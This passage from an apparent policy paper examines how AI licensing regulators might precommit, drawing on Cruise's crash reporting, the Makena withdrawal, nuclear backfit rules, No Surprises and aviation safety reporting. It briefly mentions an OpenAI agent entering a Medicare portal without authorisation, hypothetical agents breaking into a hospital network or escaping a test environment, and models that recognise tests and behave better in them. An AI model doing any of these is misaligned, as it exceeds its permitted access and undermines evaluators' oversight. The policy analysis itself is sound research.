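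The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the accident, and that the DMV had learnt of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Both may have been sincere, because the employee sharing the video had a poor internet connection, and Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. That afternoon Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without technical trouble, and they noticed the dragging and asked about it.

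Cruise's written accounts are harder to excuse. Vice reported that the company's emailed summary to the DMV mentioned the impact but not the dragging. Fortune (2024), citing documents reviewed by Bloomberg, reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman. The day after the crash, Cruise gave the full video to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but it left the dragging out of the written report it filed that afternoon and out of another about a week later. According to Luu, nobody had told the paralegal who filed the later report to add it.

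The California DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment, but not the permit for testing with a human safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) lists four legal grounds, three about safety and one about misrepresentation. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set length. Cruise could get its permits back only by satisfying the department, so the burden of proof was on the company.

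Because the DMV cited both safety and misrepresentation, nobody can tell from its order what the concealment cost Cruise. It might have suspended the same permits if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting. The later penalties are easier to interpret, because they concerned Cruise's reporting:

- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
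- Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 under an agreement of November 2024 with federal prosecutors, who can still bring the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, settled its case for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

These penalties come to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits almost certainly hurt Cruise more. It stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive and other senior managers left. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

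The dispute over whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone lasted longer than the dispute over the facts of the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a specialist in the law of automated driving, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm also did not interview the regulators. Prosecutors announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a charge that included an intent to influence the NHTSA investigation. The charge does not flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, because it concerned a written report, while much of the finding concerned the oral briefings.

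An AI regulator that made the licence depend on intent could spend a year in a similar argument. It could more quickly check whether the developer's report described what the system did. NHTSA could have made that check within hours by comparing the report with the video.

### Makena and the failed trial

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011. This route allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold when early evidence makes a benefit reasonably likely. In the original trial of 463 women, 37 per cent of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those given a placebo. The trial did not show that the babies were healthier, so the FDA required the company to run a second trial to test whether they were.

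The confirmatory trial of 1,708 participants found no benefit to newborns and no reduction in premature births, a result that BioPharma Dive dates to 2019. FDA's drug centre concluded in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) that it would not have approved Makena if both trials' results had been available at the start.

The drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The hearing took place only in October 2022 because the FDA took ten months to grant it and the parties then spent more than a year on preparations, which included disputes over documents (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). At the hearing, the drug's latest owner, Covis, agreed that the confirmatory trial had not verified a benefit to newborns, and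 the FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that it had not. The advisers also voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevented premature birth.

Covis argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and that Makena should stay on sale while the company studied it further. The drug centre looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and found none. It also thought another American trial would be infeasible while Makena stayed on sale, because few women would risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. A trial abroad would probably take a decade. A regulator that leaves a licence in place while waiting for better evidence may therefore delay or prevent the trial needed to produce it.

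The FDA withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023, refusing Covis's request for a delay. Covis had also offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily after a wind-down period, but the drug centre preferred a formal order because it would be more certain and would remove the generic versions at the same time, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*. Eight generic approvals ended with the original (FDA, 2023), although the generic makers had no part in the failed trial.

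Covis had little basis for complaining that the FDA had broken a promise, because companies that use accelerated approval know that a failed confirmatory trial normally leads to withdrawal. The FDA was carrying out the original terms. An AI regulator could likewise license a system on condition that it passed a particular test within a year, so developers would know from the start what might end the licence. The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial compares patients' health with that of patients given a placebo, while AI developers and regulators have no equally settled test for most dangerous capabilities.

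Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, but exempted cases already under way, including Makena's. The previous statute (U.S. Code, 2013) required the FDA to offer an informal hearing and left the other procedures to its regulations. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now requires the FDA to give the company notice, reasons, and the chance to meet and to appeal in writing, and to invite public comments and respond to them. The company can insist on an advisory committee only if none has already considered the withdrawal. The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.

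The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose confirmatory trial failed and suggested that patients taking it might die sooner. Pepaxto's withdrawal took 231 days from the proposal, compared with 30 months for Makena (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024, *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*). The reform may explain only part of the difference. The FDA withdrew an approval of the cancer drug Avastin in 11 months under the old procedure, and its advisers had voted 14 to 2 against Pepaxto before the formal process began. In draft guidance from December 2024, the FDA said it intends to consult its advisers whenever it considers such a withdrawal (Citeline, *Accelerated Approval*). Consulting them before proposing a withdrawal shortens the formal stage but not necessarily the whole process.

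### Pesticides and the duty to keep reporting

The EPA also depends on companies for evidence after it has registered a pesticide. The federal pesticide statute requires a company to report further factual information it obtains about unreasonable adverse effects. EPA regulations define what the company has to report, which makes it harder for the company to withhold information about an effect by privately judging the effect reasonable.

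The EPA can use these reports to require stricter instructions for use or to begin cancelling the registration. In a cancellation hearing, the EPA must first present evidence against the product, which can include the company's own reports, but the company has to persuade the agency that the product should stay registered. If the hazard is imminent, the EPA can suspend the registration while the hearing continues.

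The EPA registered Imprelis, a weedkiller made by DuPont, in 2010. The following summer, landscapers and homeowners complained that it was killing trees. Test data that DuPont supplied confirmed that Norway spruce and balsam fir were vulnerable, and helped to justify the EPA's order in August 2011 that the company stop selling Imprelis. The EPA later alleged that DuPont had failed to submit other reports of possible harm, and DuPont paid a fine of about $1.85 million in 2014 to settle the case.

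### Speed, evidence and punishment

| Case | Who held the decisive data | How fast the regulator acted | What the regulator responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Cruise, on video from the taxi | 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video | Danger and misreporting in the suspension, misreporting in the fines |
| Makena | The company, through a trial that the FDA had required | About four years after the trial result and 30 months after the proposal | A failed trial, with no finding of concealment |
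| Imprelis | DuPont, and customers whose trees were dying | Within a few months of the first complaints | Danger in the stop-sale order, alleged withholding in the fine |

The danger and the type of order probably explain the differences in speed better than anyone's honesty does. The DMV and the EPA faced damage that could recur at any time, and both could halt the activity without a prior hearing. The FDA was permanently withdrawing an approval, the company had a right to contest the decision first, and the main objection to the drug was that it did not work.

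An AI regulator would often have less outside evidence than the DMV or the EPA. The Cruise crash happened on a public street, where firefighters had to free the woman from under the taxi, and in the EPA's case anyone could see the dead spruces. A fault in a model that a developer uses only internally may leave no trace outside the company's logs. Procedures like the FDA's might also be too slow. Even 231 days is a long time for a frontier model, so an AI regulator would probably rely more on suspending licences or tightening their terms than on revoking them.

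### Should honest developers keep their terms?

A regulator could adopt a simple rule that developers keep their licensing terms if they disclose their safety data honestly and lose them if they conceal it. The rule would remove the reward for concealment and protect most developers that relied on their licences in good faith. None of the three cases followed this rule. The drug statute allows the same expedited withdrawal when an honestly conducted trial fails as when advertising is misleading.

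The rule is hardest to defend when a developer honestly reports a severe danger. Suppose a developer discovers after release that its model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and tells the regulator the same day. Under the rule, the model stays on sale on its old terms. A regulator with a duty to protect the public could not accept that, and developers would not believe a promise to do so. But if the regulator makes an exception for severe dangers, the rule no longer encourages developers to be honest about the facts the regulator most needs to know.

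The harmful system from the earlier worked example shows how much is lost under the rule. The system earns the developer 1 per period and costs society 10. Period 2 has a weight of 2, and withdrawing the system costs the developer 6. Suppose only the developer discovers the harm in period 1. If it reports the harm and the regulator withdraws the system, it loses 6. If it stays silent, it loses 6 only if the regulator finds out anyway, and otherwise earns 2, so it does better by staying silent unless detection is certain.

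If developers who disclose honestly keep their terms, the developer earns 2 by reporting and gains nothing by staying silent. But the regulator has then given up the power to act on the report, so society loses 20 in period 2, when withdrawing the system would have meant a loss of only 6.

The regulator could instead withdraw the system, repay some of an honest developer's losses and fine developers that conceal harm. In the table, a developer that conceals the harm and gets caught always bears the reversal cost of 6 itself.

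| Treatment of a developer that reports | Fine for concealment | Developer's result from reporting | Chance of detection needed for it to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| System withdrawn, no repayment | 0 | −6 | 100% |
| System withdrawn, no repayment | 8 | −6 | More than 50% |
| System withdrawn, reversal cost repaid | 0 | 0 | More than 25% |
| System withdrawn, reversal cost repaid | 8 | 0 | More than 12.5% |
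| Developer keeps its terms | 0 | 2 | Any chance |

With repayment and a fine of 8, the regulator gets the report and removes the danger, provided it would discover more than one in eight concealed faults without a report. The repayment should cover only dangers the developer discovered after getting its licence, because full repayment would otherwise attract developers that already knew their systems were harmful. The regulator would therefore need dated test records showing when the developer learnt of the harm.

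A more workable promise would cover how the regulator treats an honest developer, while leaving the regulator free to deal with the danger. The regulator could promise to waive penalties, choose the narrowest order that removes the danger, and decide within a fixed time whether the developer's repair was good enough. It could also promise to leave unrelated terms alone, so that reporting a security flaw would not lead to stricter conditions elsewhere in the licence. The DMV's order against Cruise was narrow in this way, since the company could still test cars with a human ready to take over. If a developer concealed the danger, the regulator could impose a broader suspension and require proof that the developer's other reports were accurate.

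The regulator would also have to define what counts as an honest report, and the Cruise case shows that this is not straightforward. Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video and an incomplete report on the same afternoon. An AI developer could similarly send a regulator millions of transcripts without pointing out the one in which an agent broke into a hospital's network. The licence should therefore require a written account of specified facts by a deadline, with the raw records as supporting evidence.

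A developer that had missed a strict deadline would have little reason to come forward if the penalty had already reached its maximum. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 2 November, nine days after losing its permits. A penalty that rose with each week of silence would still give a developer reason to make a late correction.

If several developers' models have the same flaw and only one developer reports it, an order against that developer sends its customers to rivals whose models are just as dangerous. The regulator could require every licensed developer to test for the flaw and apply the same restriction to every model that has it. The developer that reported the flaw would still face the restriction, but it would not lose business to companies that had failed to report the flaw or never looked for it.

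Even so, a regulator could not always pay or threaten enough to get an honest report. Withdrawing a leading model might cost its developer billions, which few governments would want to repay. The chance of finding a fault hidden in internal logs may also be well below one in eight. If the chance of detection in the example were only 2 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 92 even if the regulator repaid the reversal cost. For dangers this severe, the regulator would do better to raise the chance of detection, for instance by placing inspectors inside the company or rewarding employees who report what their managers have hidden.

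## Devices that restrict a regulator in advance

A developer that reports a serious danger cannot expect the regulator to ignore it. But the developer might believe a narrower promise, such as one to demand only what the danger requires, if that promise rested on more than the regulator's goodwill. A precommitment device is a rule, procedure, payment or institution that makes it harder or less attractive for a regulator to depart from its promise. Regulators of nuclear plants, wildlife, drugs and aviation have all worked under such devices, and each device still let the regulator depart from its promise in some circumstances. How well a device protects a licence holder depends largely on how broad those circumstances are and who decides when they apply.

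### A higher burden for new demands

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) initially licenses a reactor for up to 40 years, so it learns much about a plant after approving it. Its current backfitting rule, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, covers changes it requires to a licensed plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation, whether they result from a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an existing one. If the rule covered only new regulations, staff could avoid it by reinterpreting existing regulations to tighten a licence.

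Before imposing an ordinary backfit, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, and that the increase justifies the cost at that plant. The NRC can also consider plant downtime, the radiation dose to workers, any added complexity and its own workload.

The NRC's first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed the agency to order a backfit if it would add substantial protection, but did not require the agency to weigh the cost. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the head of an NRC reform task force reported that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and may sometimes have made plants less safe. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that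 some backfits had bypassed even the agency's newer procedures because managers and technical staff disagreed about what counted as a backfit.

The NRC added the cost test in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued. It argued that the law never allowed the NRC to weigh costs when deciding on a backfit. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted part of this argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The court held that the Atomic Energy Act creates two levels of safety. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" whatever it costs. It may also require improvements beyond that level, and may weigh the costs of those improvements as strictly as it likes.

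The NRC had intended to ignore costs when enforcing its existing standard of adequate protection but consider them when deciding whether to raise it. The court ruled that the NRC could not consider costs at either stage, and struck down the whole rule because its wording was vague enough to allow what the NRC intended. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version on its face a year later, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

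The rewritten rule lets the NRC skip the cost test in three cases: when a change is needed to make a plant comply with its licence, the regulations or the operator's own written commitments; when the plant needs the change for adequate protection; and when the NRC redefines what level of protection is adequate. The NRC must document its reasons, although in an emergency it can do so afterwards. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC has to order it, however much the operator has already spent on the plant. The court cited a 1961 decision in which the Supreme Court said that a company building a reactor without an operating licence did so "at its own risk".

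An AI law could adopt the same two levels, but it would need to define adequate protection precisely. Otherwise, the regulator could describe almost any new demand as necessary for adequate protection. The compliance exception carries a similar risk, because a licence condition such as "state-of-the-art safeguards" would let the regulator present each new demand as enforcement of an old one.

Even a clear rule might not remove the ratchet effect. In the earlier licensing example, moving from lenient to strict terms cost a low-cost developer 3 more per period and a high-cost developer 5 more. Suppose strict terms would save the public 4 per period. Under a cost test alone, the regulator could tighten the low-cost developer's terms but not the high-cost developer's, so the low-cost developer would still gain by hiding its costs. If the regulator could demand only improvements worth more than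 5, it would have to keep both developers on lenient terms. Any improvement it could demand would pass the cost test for both, so neither would have a reason to hide its costs. But the public would go without an improvement worth 4 that the low-cost developer could have made for 3.

There is good evidence that the backfit rule has changed the NRC's decisions. According to Morgan Lewis' *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016), the agency's executive director granted an appeal by Exelon, a power company, against a backfit in September 2016. Staff had tried to impose it under the compliance exception, which would have let them skip the cost-benefit justification.

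The backfit rule restricted some of the NRC's responses to the Fukushima disaster but not others. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off most of the power at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. An NRC task force found no imminent risk at American plants but recommended improvements. A year after the disaster, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power, which it treated as necessary for adequate protection. It also ordered plants to install reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold spent fuel. Staff had proposed treating the gauges as necessary for adequate protection too, but the commissioners disagreed. Instead of justifying the gauges with a cost-benefit analysis, the NRC "administratively" exempted the order from the backfit rule, although the rule contains no such exception.

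The rule had more effect in January 2019, when the commissioners voted on a permanent regulation. Staff wanted plants to prepare for floods and earthquakes as currently estimated, and to meet new requirements for training, drills and emergency procedures. Three of the five commissioners removed these requirements because they found no basis for concluding that the changes would substantially increase protection (Morgan Lewis, *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident*, 2019). The majority pointed out that the NRC could still act plant by plant through a separate process, under which operators had to reassess their hazards. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) that plants could keep relying on hazard estimates made with obsolete methods when the plants were built.

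The requirements that survived mostly codified the 2012 orders. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) put the extra cost at about $110,000 per site, since plants had already done most of the work. Earlier, after a public comment, the NRC had also dropped requirements for assessing radiation doses from several sources at once because it had not properly justified them under the backfit rule, according to its *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*.

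The backfit rule was the same in 2012 and 2019, but the commissioners and the political pressure on them had changed. The rule gave the 2019 majority a legal reason to refuse requirements that it may have disliked anyway. This history doesn't show that operators disclosed more about their plants because the rule protected them. Operators also had less choice about disclosure than an AI developer has, because the NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant.

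A more recent proposal would let a permit outlast the regulator's commitment to some of the findings behind it. An early site permit settles most questions about a location before a company applies to build a reactor there. It currently lasts at most 20 years before renewal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported in July 2026 that the NRC wants to let companies keep these permits indefinitely, but to treat time-sensitive information, such as data on earthquakes and population, as settled for only 20 years unless the holder updates it. An AI licence could work the same way over a much shorter period. The developer might keep its licence for five years, while the regulator treated each capability test as settled for only six months.

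### A guarantee against new demands

Landowners have had a stronger guarantee than nuclear operators. The US Endangered Species Act prohibits killing or harming protected animals, and harm can include destroying their habitat. Since 1982, landowners who want to build houses or cut timber have been able to get a permit to harm some animals incidentally if they carry out a habitat conservation plan. Permits can last for decades, and landowners feared that the government would later ask for more land or money. In 1994, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt announced a policy called No Surprises, which he summed up as "a deal is a deal". The government's two wildlife agencies made it a formal rule in 1998.

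The rule separates later events into two categories. Changed circumstances are those that the agency and the landowner could reasonably foresee and plan for, such as a fire in a fire-prone area. The landowner has to carry out any response included in the plan, but as long as the landowner is following the plan, the agency can't demand other responses without the landowner's consent. Unforeseen circumstances are those that nobody could reasonably have anticipated and that substantially harm the species. The agency has to prove that they exist. Even then, it can only adjust the plan's existing measures, and it can't require more land, water or money, or new restrictions on land use, without the landowner's consent.

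The government may still protect the species at its own expense, for example by buying other habitat. The rule therefore determines who pays for further protection when new knowledge shows it is needed. It also gives the agency a strong reason to list as many foreseeable events as it can before signing.

Under a 1999 rule, the US Fish and Wildlife Service could revoke a permit despite the guarantee if continuing the permitted activity would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild and nobody had fixed the problem in time. The Service regarded revocation as a last resort.

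Environmental and Native American groups led by the Spirit of the Sage Council challenged both rules. In 2003 a federal judge struck down the revocation rule because the Service had adopted it without proper public comment. He also sent the No Surprises rule back to the agencies because he could not judge the guarantee without knowing when the government could end it. In 2004 he barred the Service from giving new guarantees until it had reconsidered the revocation rule. The Service adopted that rule again in December, after public comment, and the same court upheld both rules in 2007. The lawsuit took years partly because the agencies had set the terms of the guarantee before properly adopting the rule for revoking it.

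Approvals of habitat conservation plans rose sharply at about the time of the guarantee. The government approved only 14 plans in the programme's first decade, but had approved more than 200 by late 1997. The guarantee can't account for the whole increase, because Babbitt was also promoting the plans heavily during those years and new species listings gave more landowners a reason to apply. The increase also doesn't show that the species did better. A 1999 review led by the ecologist Peter Kareiva found that many plans lacked the data or monitoring needed to tell whether they were working.

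The first half of the rule would suit AI quite well. A developer and a regulator could agree in advance what the developer will do if somebody steals the model's weights, users find a way round its refusals, or an agent leaves its test environment. The second half is harder to transfer. If a landowner's plan fails, the government can often help the species somewhere else. With an AI model, outsiders can reduce the harm a little, for instance by repairing the software the model might attack, but usually only the developer can change the model. Unforeseen events would also be more common than in forestry, so a guarantee that the regulator won't respond to them would be worse for the public.

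### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long a regulator may take to decide, but not what it decides. In licensing, a deadline could stop an agency from leaving a developer suspended for a year while the agency considers a repair.

The best-known evidence comes from the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA commits to reviewing most applications within a fixed period. The standard period was at first 12 months and later 10, with 6 months for priority drugs. The FDA can meet the deadline by approving the drug, refusing approval, or listing what is missing, and it can take three more months if the company submits a major amendment late in the review.

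Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2008. They found that the law had concentrated approvals in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. As first published, the results were:

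| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems, so reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the results considerably. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that there was no significant difference once these were corrected. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and reran the analysis, but kept their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

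The study was observational, so it can't show that hurried reviews caused the problems. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend the full period on difficult ones, which would be more likely to cause problems anyway. The bunching of approvals is better established than the harm. The bunching shows that a deadline can change an agency's behaviour even when missing it doesn't lead to automatic approval.

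The effect of a deadline on a reopened AI licence would depend on what happens when it passes. If a suspension lapsed after 60 days unless the regulator justified it, a developer could benefit by supplying its logs slowly. If the suspension continued until the regulator decided, the regulator could benefit from waiting. A law could pause the deadline while the developer owed information and require the regulator to issue a written decision within, say, 30 days of receiving it. An agency with too few technical staff might still meet the deadline by choosing whichever decision was easier to write.

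### Limits on the use of reported data

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

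The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency to people who reported mistakes. Pilots still had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their certificates. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports under what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may telephone for more details. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the sender and remove identifying details from the report. The FAA receives warnings about hazards and can search the anonymous reports, but does not learn from NASA who sent them. FAA regulations also prohibit the agency from using the reports to punish anyone.

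When the FAA discovers the same violation another way, for example from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person can show that they reported it to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. It also doesn't cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

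The FAA can promise not to punish pilots who report a hazard and still fix the hazard, because it can usually do so without knowing who reported it. If several pilots misread the same chart, the FAA can redraw the chart. The promise covers the pilots' past conduct, and the FAA remains free to change procedures for everybody. A pilot loses little from a clearer chart, so this freedom does not discourage reporting.

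NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, so people in aviation do use the system. How much the waiver contributed is unknown, because nobody ran a comparable system without one. People who know they have broken a rule have a selfish reason to report, since the returned strip can protect them from a penalty. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report.

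The system would transfer to AI most easily for faults that many developers share. If a new technique defeated most models' safeguards, a company could report it to a neutral body, which could warn the others without saying who reported it. Individual employees could report to it too. But when the fault lies in one company's licensed model, the regulator has to know which model it is before it can act. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator might also identify the company from an anonymous description.

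Copying the aviation exclusions could also remove protection where the regulator most needs reports. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without authorisation, which would normally be a crime if a person did it deliberately. A scheme that excluded every apparent crime might have excluded the report of this incident, even though nobody at the company intended the break-in. An AI scheme could instead exclude only crimes that the company's staff committed knowingly.

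### Terms that depend on the evidence

A regulator can also agree at the start how future evidence will change the terms. Makena's approval worked roughly this way, since the company knew that a failed confirmatory trial would normally end the approval. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* develops this idea into a theory of licences for AI systems that the regulator can test only from the outside.

In the model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market. Its licence is a formula that sets how much it may charge for its service, based on how its system performs on tests. The licences on offer should be designed so that a developer whose system breaks the rules expects to earn no more than the fee and stays out, while one whose system complies expects to earn more than the fee under at least one licence and enters. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which developer is which, because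 each decides whether to enter based on what it expects to earn.

By the main theorem, a regulator can enforce a safety rule in this way only if every random mixture of prohibited systems is also prohibited (the set of prohibited test distributions must be convex and closed). Suppose a rule requires a score above 80 on both a cyber test and a biology test. System A scores 100 and 70, and system B scores 70 and 100, so each breaks the rule. A developer that sends half its users to each system averages 85 on both tests and appears to comply.

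No formula can exclude the mixture without also excluding an honest developer whose single system produces the same pattern of results. If a developer expects neither A nor B to earn more than the fee, it can't expect a mixture of them to earn more. The honest developer's results imply the same expected earnings, so it would stay out too.

The paper suggests either prohibiting the mixtures, which excludes some compliant developers, or replacing the separate thresholds with a weighted average. Under an average, however, a strong score on the cyber test could offset a dangerous one on the biology test. A regulator that cared about each danger separately would have good reason to prohibit the mixtures instead.

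When evidence arrives gradually, the formula can take the form of a series of bets. Suppose the system has to pass more than 90 per cent of tests. Let *h* be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let *λ* be the size of the bet, which the developer chooses within limits. The developer starts with an allowance equal to its fee, and each test multiplies the allowance by:

1 + *λ*(*h* − 0.9)

With *λ* = 0.5, a pass multiplies the allowance by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. If the true pass rate is 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 1, so the developer can't expect to gain. Below that rate, it expects to lose. The table shows the allowance after 100 tests if the fee is 10 and the regulator has set a high enough cap.

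| Passes | Failures | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 51.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 85 | 15 | 0.1 |

When a licence sets the developer's allowance by a fixed formula, poor results lower the allowance and good results raise it. The developer accepts these terms at the start, so the regulator never has to reopen the licence to tighten it. This protects the developer from later changes to the formula while still protecting the public, because the allowance depends on evidence.

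The regulator must still commit to the formula. A developer that is confident in its system will bet more, so the size of its bet reveals some of its private safety data. A regulator that could rewrite the formula next year might raise the required pass rate for developers that had bet heavily. Developers would foresee this and bet less, which is the ratchet effect again.

The evidence for these licences so far comes from simulations and small experiments. In one test, two image classifiers had to identify birds without relying on the background. The classifier trained to avoid this shortcut reached the maximum allowance of 250, while the ordinary one did not earn back its fee of 15. No government has used such a licence, so there is no evidence on how a company would respond to one.

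*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing* applies betting to regulatory markets, in which private firms compete to supply regulation under goals set by government. Competition could tempt these firms to be lenient. The paper's dynamic licences use the outcomes people experience as a signal for enforcement, which is meant to separate models that serve public welfare from those that violate it.

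The two papers depend on different measurements. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* assumes that the regulator can draw test cases representative of real use and turn each result into a number. It also assumes that developers know how their systems will perform and base their decisions on expected profit. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would break the first assumption. Dynamic licensing relies on outcomes that people experience, which a model can't improve by recognising a test. But somebody would have to collect those outcomes and trace them to the right model, and a fraud victim may not know which model, if any, the fraudster used.

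Rare disasters are hard to guard against with any licence of this kind. If the rule allowed at most one failure in 10,000 tests, even the largest permitted bet would raise the allowance by only about 0.01 per cent for each pass, so the developer would need roughly 6,900 passes in a row to double it. Waiting for real-world outcomes would be worse, because the first informative result might be the disaster itself.

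### Delegation

A legislature can let an independent body decide whether to reopen a licence, or only whether an exception applies. The body could determine whether a regulator wants more monitoring because of a danger or only because the monitoring is cheap. Like the testing body described earlier, it could keep the developer's raw data to itself and tell the regulator only whether the new demand was justified.

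Economists have studied delegation most closely in central banking. A government that has promised low inflation may later be tempted to let inflation rise to increase employment, and workers who expect this ask for higher wages at once. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that the government could do better by appointing a central banker who disliked inflation more than it did, but this banker would respond too little to economic shocks. A licensing tribunal chosen for its reluctance to upset developers' plans would likewise keep more promises but might be slow to respond to a new danger.

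Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation. This suggests that delegation works, although voters' dislike of inflation may explain both the low inflation and the central banks' independence. Inflation is also easier to measure than AI safety, so the public can see when a central bank has missed its target but not whether a tribunal was right to reject a safeguard.

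A regulatory body needs to be independent of the companies it oversees as well as the government. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. Regulatory markets carry a similar risk, because developers could choose the most lenient private regulator.

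Delegation matters for the other devices too, since someone has to decide when their exceptions apply.

| Device | What it restricts | When the regulator can still act | Who decides | Evidence of changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear backfit rule | New demands on licensed plants | For adequate protection or compliance | The NRC, subject to the courts | The NRC dropped several requirements |
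| No Surprises | New demands for land, water, money or land-use limits | Under measures already in the plan, or by revocation if the species' survival is at risk | The wildlife agencies, subject to the courts | Many more plans after 1994, with several possible causes |
| Drug review deadlines | Time taken to decide | By refusing approval or asking for more data | The FDA | Approvals bunched before deadlines |
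| Aviation safety reporting | Penalties and use of reports | Against hazards, and against people in excluded cases | NASA screens reports and the FAA decides on penalties | Over two million reports, but no comparison without the waiver |
| Evidence-contingent licence | Changes to the formula | As the formula provides | Whoever chooses and scores the tests | Simulations and small experiments only |
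| Independent body | The regulator's control over the decision | With the body's agreement | The body, unless the legislature overrides it | Lower inflation under independent central banks |

In most of these cases, the agency that made the promise also decides, at least at first, whether it may break that promise. The clearest example is the NRC, which exempted the spent-fuel gauges from its own rule. A separate body could have refused the exemption, but the government could then have pressured that body.

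The NRC is itself an independent body, with five commissioners who serve staggered five-year terms and no more than three from the same party. In May 2025 President Donald Trump nonetheless issued an executive order directing it to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. The licensing overhaul of July 2026 follows from the order. Among other changes, it would make it harder for the NRC to impose design changes on certain reactors during construction, according to Power Magazine. A developer might welcome that change, but a president could use the same means to obtain stricter rules from an independent commission.

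Statutes, budgets, appointments and courts can all restrict an independent body, and the legislature or the government controls most of them. A second body set up to guard the first would have the same problem. A legislature can, however, attach a penalty to interference. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government may do best by keeping the power to override its central bank, but with a penalty large enough that it would use the power only in extreme circumstances.

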